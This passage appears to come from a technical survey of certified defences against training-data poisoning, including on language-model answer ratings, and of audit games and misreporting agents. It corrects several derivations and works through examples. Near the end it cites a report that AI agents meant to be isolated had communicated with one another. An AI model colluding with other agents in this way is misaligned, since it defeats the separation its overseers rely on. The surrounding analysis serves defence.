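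Classifiers are harder because the model adjusts its weights only after a point that it gets wrong or classifies correctly by too small a margin. Bose and colleagues represent this with a variable q_i for each honest training point, which is 1 if the point triggers an adjustment and 0 otherwise. They relax q_i to allow any value between 0 and 1, and replace the products of q_i and the weights with new variables subject to linear constraints. In the relaxed problem, an honest point can partly trigger an adjustment, in whatever way does the most harm. They also consider only quadratic functions λ, a restriction that can loosen the bound but cannot make it invalid. The resulting problem is convex, but more general than an LP.

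(The dual in the paper needs correcting before anyone relies on it. It leaves some of the prices out of one constraint, and the derivation assumes that the products of q_i and the weights are never negative, although weights can be. Either slip can make the bound too low.)

The corrected derivation gives an upper bound on the long-run average loss for every adaptive strategy within the assumptions. It does not bound the loss at a particular moment, and it covers only linear classifiers. For images, Bose and colleagues therefore used a pretrained neural network to extract features, reduced these to 30, and applied the method to a linear classifier that takes them as input.

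Bose and colleagues tested the classifier on pairs of classes from three image collections, with 1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned. They tried three attacks: flipping a label, changing a point in one large step, and changing it in several small steps. The loss always stayed below the certificate. They plot both but give no figures for the gap, so the tests do not measure how loose the certificate is. Part of any gap may also come from the attacks, since a better one could do more damage.

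The certificate can still help a developer choose training settings. Bose and colleagues pick the learning rate and the penalty on large weights by minimising the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certified loss. They also applied the method to ratings of how helpful and correct a language model's answers are. On that data, models trained with badly chosen settings had higher certified losses and were more vulnerable to the attacks.

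Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid relaxations because they can give overly conservative or uninformative bounds. They describe the attack, every training step and the final test in one large programme with yes-or-no variables and products of variables. Solving it completely gives both the worst attack and an exact guarantee. So far they have done this only for small linear models, and the guarantee holds for only one set of starting weights and one order of the training data.

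### Looking for clues before an audit

An auditor can make better use of a small budget by first looking for signs of trouble. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, AAAI 2026) adds this step to a security game. The attacker knows the defender's policy and chooses one target. The defender then investigates some targets cheaply, and an investigation is more likely to turn up a clue if the attacker chose that target. She uses the results to decide which targets to audit.

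With 50 targets, there are more than a thousand trillion combinations of clues. Liu and Shen therefore let the decision to audit a target depend only on whether there is a clue at that target. This restricts only the defender, so she can carry out the resulting plan, but a better plan may exist.

For each target the attacker might prefer, Liu and Shen ask how large an audit budget the defender needs to cap the attacker's gain at a given level. A lower cap requires a larger budget, so a binary search finds the lowest cap her budget allows. The printed algorithm calculates the search's midpoint as half the difference between the upper and lower bounds, but it should use half their sum. Liu and Shen state that each step of the search is a convex programme, which a computer can solve efficiently.

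A small example contradicts this. Suppose investigations always find a clue at the attacked target and never find one elsewhere, and the defender wants to catch an attack on either of two targets with probability 1/2. If she investigates a target with probability x, she has to audit it with probability y when there is no clue, where x + (1 − x)y = 1/2. Raising x from 0 to 1/4 lowers y from 1/2 to 1/3, and raising x from 1/4 to 1/2 lowers y by twice as much, to 0. If she has half an investigation to use on average, she should therefore use it all on one target instead of dividing it between the two. Such increasing returns make the problem non-convex.

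They arise because the defender's rule treats a target that she investigated without finding a clue like one that she never investigated. If she keeps track of the difference, the problem becomes an LP. For target i, let x_i be the probability of an investigation, p_i the chance that it finds a clue after an attack, and r_i the probability that she audits the target without investigating it. Let s_i be x_i times the probability of an audit after an investigation that found nothing. If she always audits after a clue, she catches an attack on target i with probability

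r_i + p_i x_i + (1 − p_i)s_i, where 0 ≤ r_i ≤ 1 − x_i and 0 ≤ s_i ≤ x_i.

The expected cost of the audits is linear in the same variables, so solving one linear programme for each target the attacker might prefer replaces the binary search. The resulting plan is at least as good as Liu and Shen's.

In experiments averaged over 100 random games, even small investigation budgets noticeably improved the defender's results. Investigations also saved more audit resources than they used. These results assume that the probabilities of finding a clue are known. The budgets also hold only on average, so on some days the defender may find more clues than she can follow up.

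### People who misreport

Some of the people an auditor checks may misreport to get money, without meaning to harm anyone. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a US welfare programme that pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets and can verify only some of the claims. An annotator who is paid more for claiming expertise would pose a similar problem.

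Each person in their model has a true type and reports a type, which determines the payment. An audit reveals every lie, and the liar pays a penalty. The expected gain from falsely reporting type k is

payment for k − (audit probability for k) × (penalty for k).

The gain from a given lie is the same for every liar, whatever their true type. People lie if the largest such gain exceeds their payment for honesty, and tell the truth if it is smaller. If the two are equal, Das and colleagues assume that people do whatever is worst for the auditor, which is the opposite of the convention in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

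With this cautious assumption, the auditor may not have a best policy. The paper gives an example with two equally common types, using payoffs, so here larger is better. Honest reports pay 1 and 2, the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4, and an audit costs 1. The auditor values honest reports at 3 and 4 and false ones at nothing. If she audits claims for the higher payment with probability 1/4, the lower type is indifferent and may lie, which gives the auditor a payoff of 0.25. At any higher probability everyone is honest, and her payoff approaches 1.875 as the probability falls towards 1/4, but never reaches it.

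A small safety margin solves the problem, and with an audit probability of 0.26 her payoff is 1.87. Das and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the best possible payoff as the auditor wants, in time proportional to the square of the number of types. They also show that adjusting the audit probabilities to the reports received gives no advantage under their assumptions, one of which is that no individual can noticeably change the overall distribution of reports.

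### Enforced and expected limits

A certificate covers any attacker who stays within the assumed limits. The defender enforces and checks some of these limits, but only expects the others to hold. The table shows what can happen in the earlier examples if a limit is wrong.

| Assumed limit | How to enforce or check it | If the limit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned points lie between −1 and 1 | Clip every point before training | With points of up to 10, the estimate shifts by 0.1 instead of 0.01 |
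| The attacker supplies 1 per cent of the data | Verify accounts and cap what each contributes | With 5 per cent, the estimate shifts by 0.05 instead of 0.01 |
| Investigations always find a clue after an attack | Keep records that the attacker cannot alter | If they find one half the time, a defender who relies on them catches 25 per cent of attacks instead of 50 |
| Audits reveal every lie | Repeat some audits independently | If they reveal 90 per cent, the auditor's payoff falls from 1.87 to 0.21 |

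Bose and colleagues' certificate combines both kinds of limit. The learner can enforce the limit on the size of each point by rescaling the data, but the limit on the share of poisoned points depends on an estimate of how many users are hostile. Sosnin and colleagues' assumptions about the starting weights and the order of the data are easier to defend, because the developer controls both.

Defenders also often assume that attackers act separately. If an attack needs 250 corrupted samples, ten annotators who can each corrupt 30 are harmless on their own, but together they can corrupt 300. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. Unless a developer checks that accounts or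 agents really are separate, she should plan for one attacker with their combined resources.

A cautious planner would keep the limits on the attacker that she enforces and relax those she only expects to hold. Some of these relaxations reduce her payoff only slightly. If the auditor in the misreporting example allows for audits that miss 10 per cent of lies, she raises the audit probability from 0.26 to 0.28, and her payoff falls from 1.87 to 1.86.

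Relaxing the assumed limit on the share of poisoned data weakens the guarantee much more. If the attacker might supply all of the data, he can move the estimate anywhere between −1 and 1, and the certificate is useless. The developer therefore needs a limit she can enforce. If she verifies every account and lets none supply more than 0.1 per cent of the data, she can certify that each hostile account shifts the estimate by at most 0.001, even though she doesn't know how many there are.
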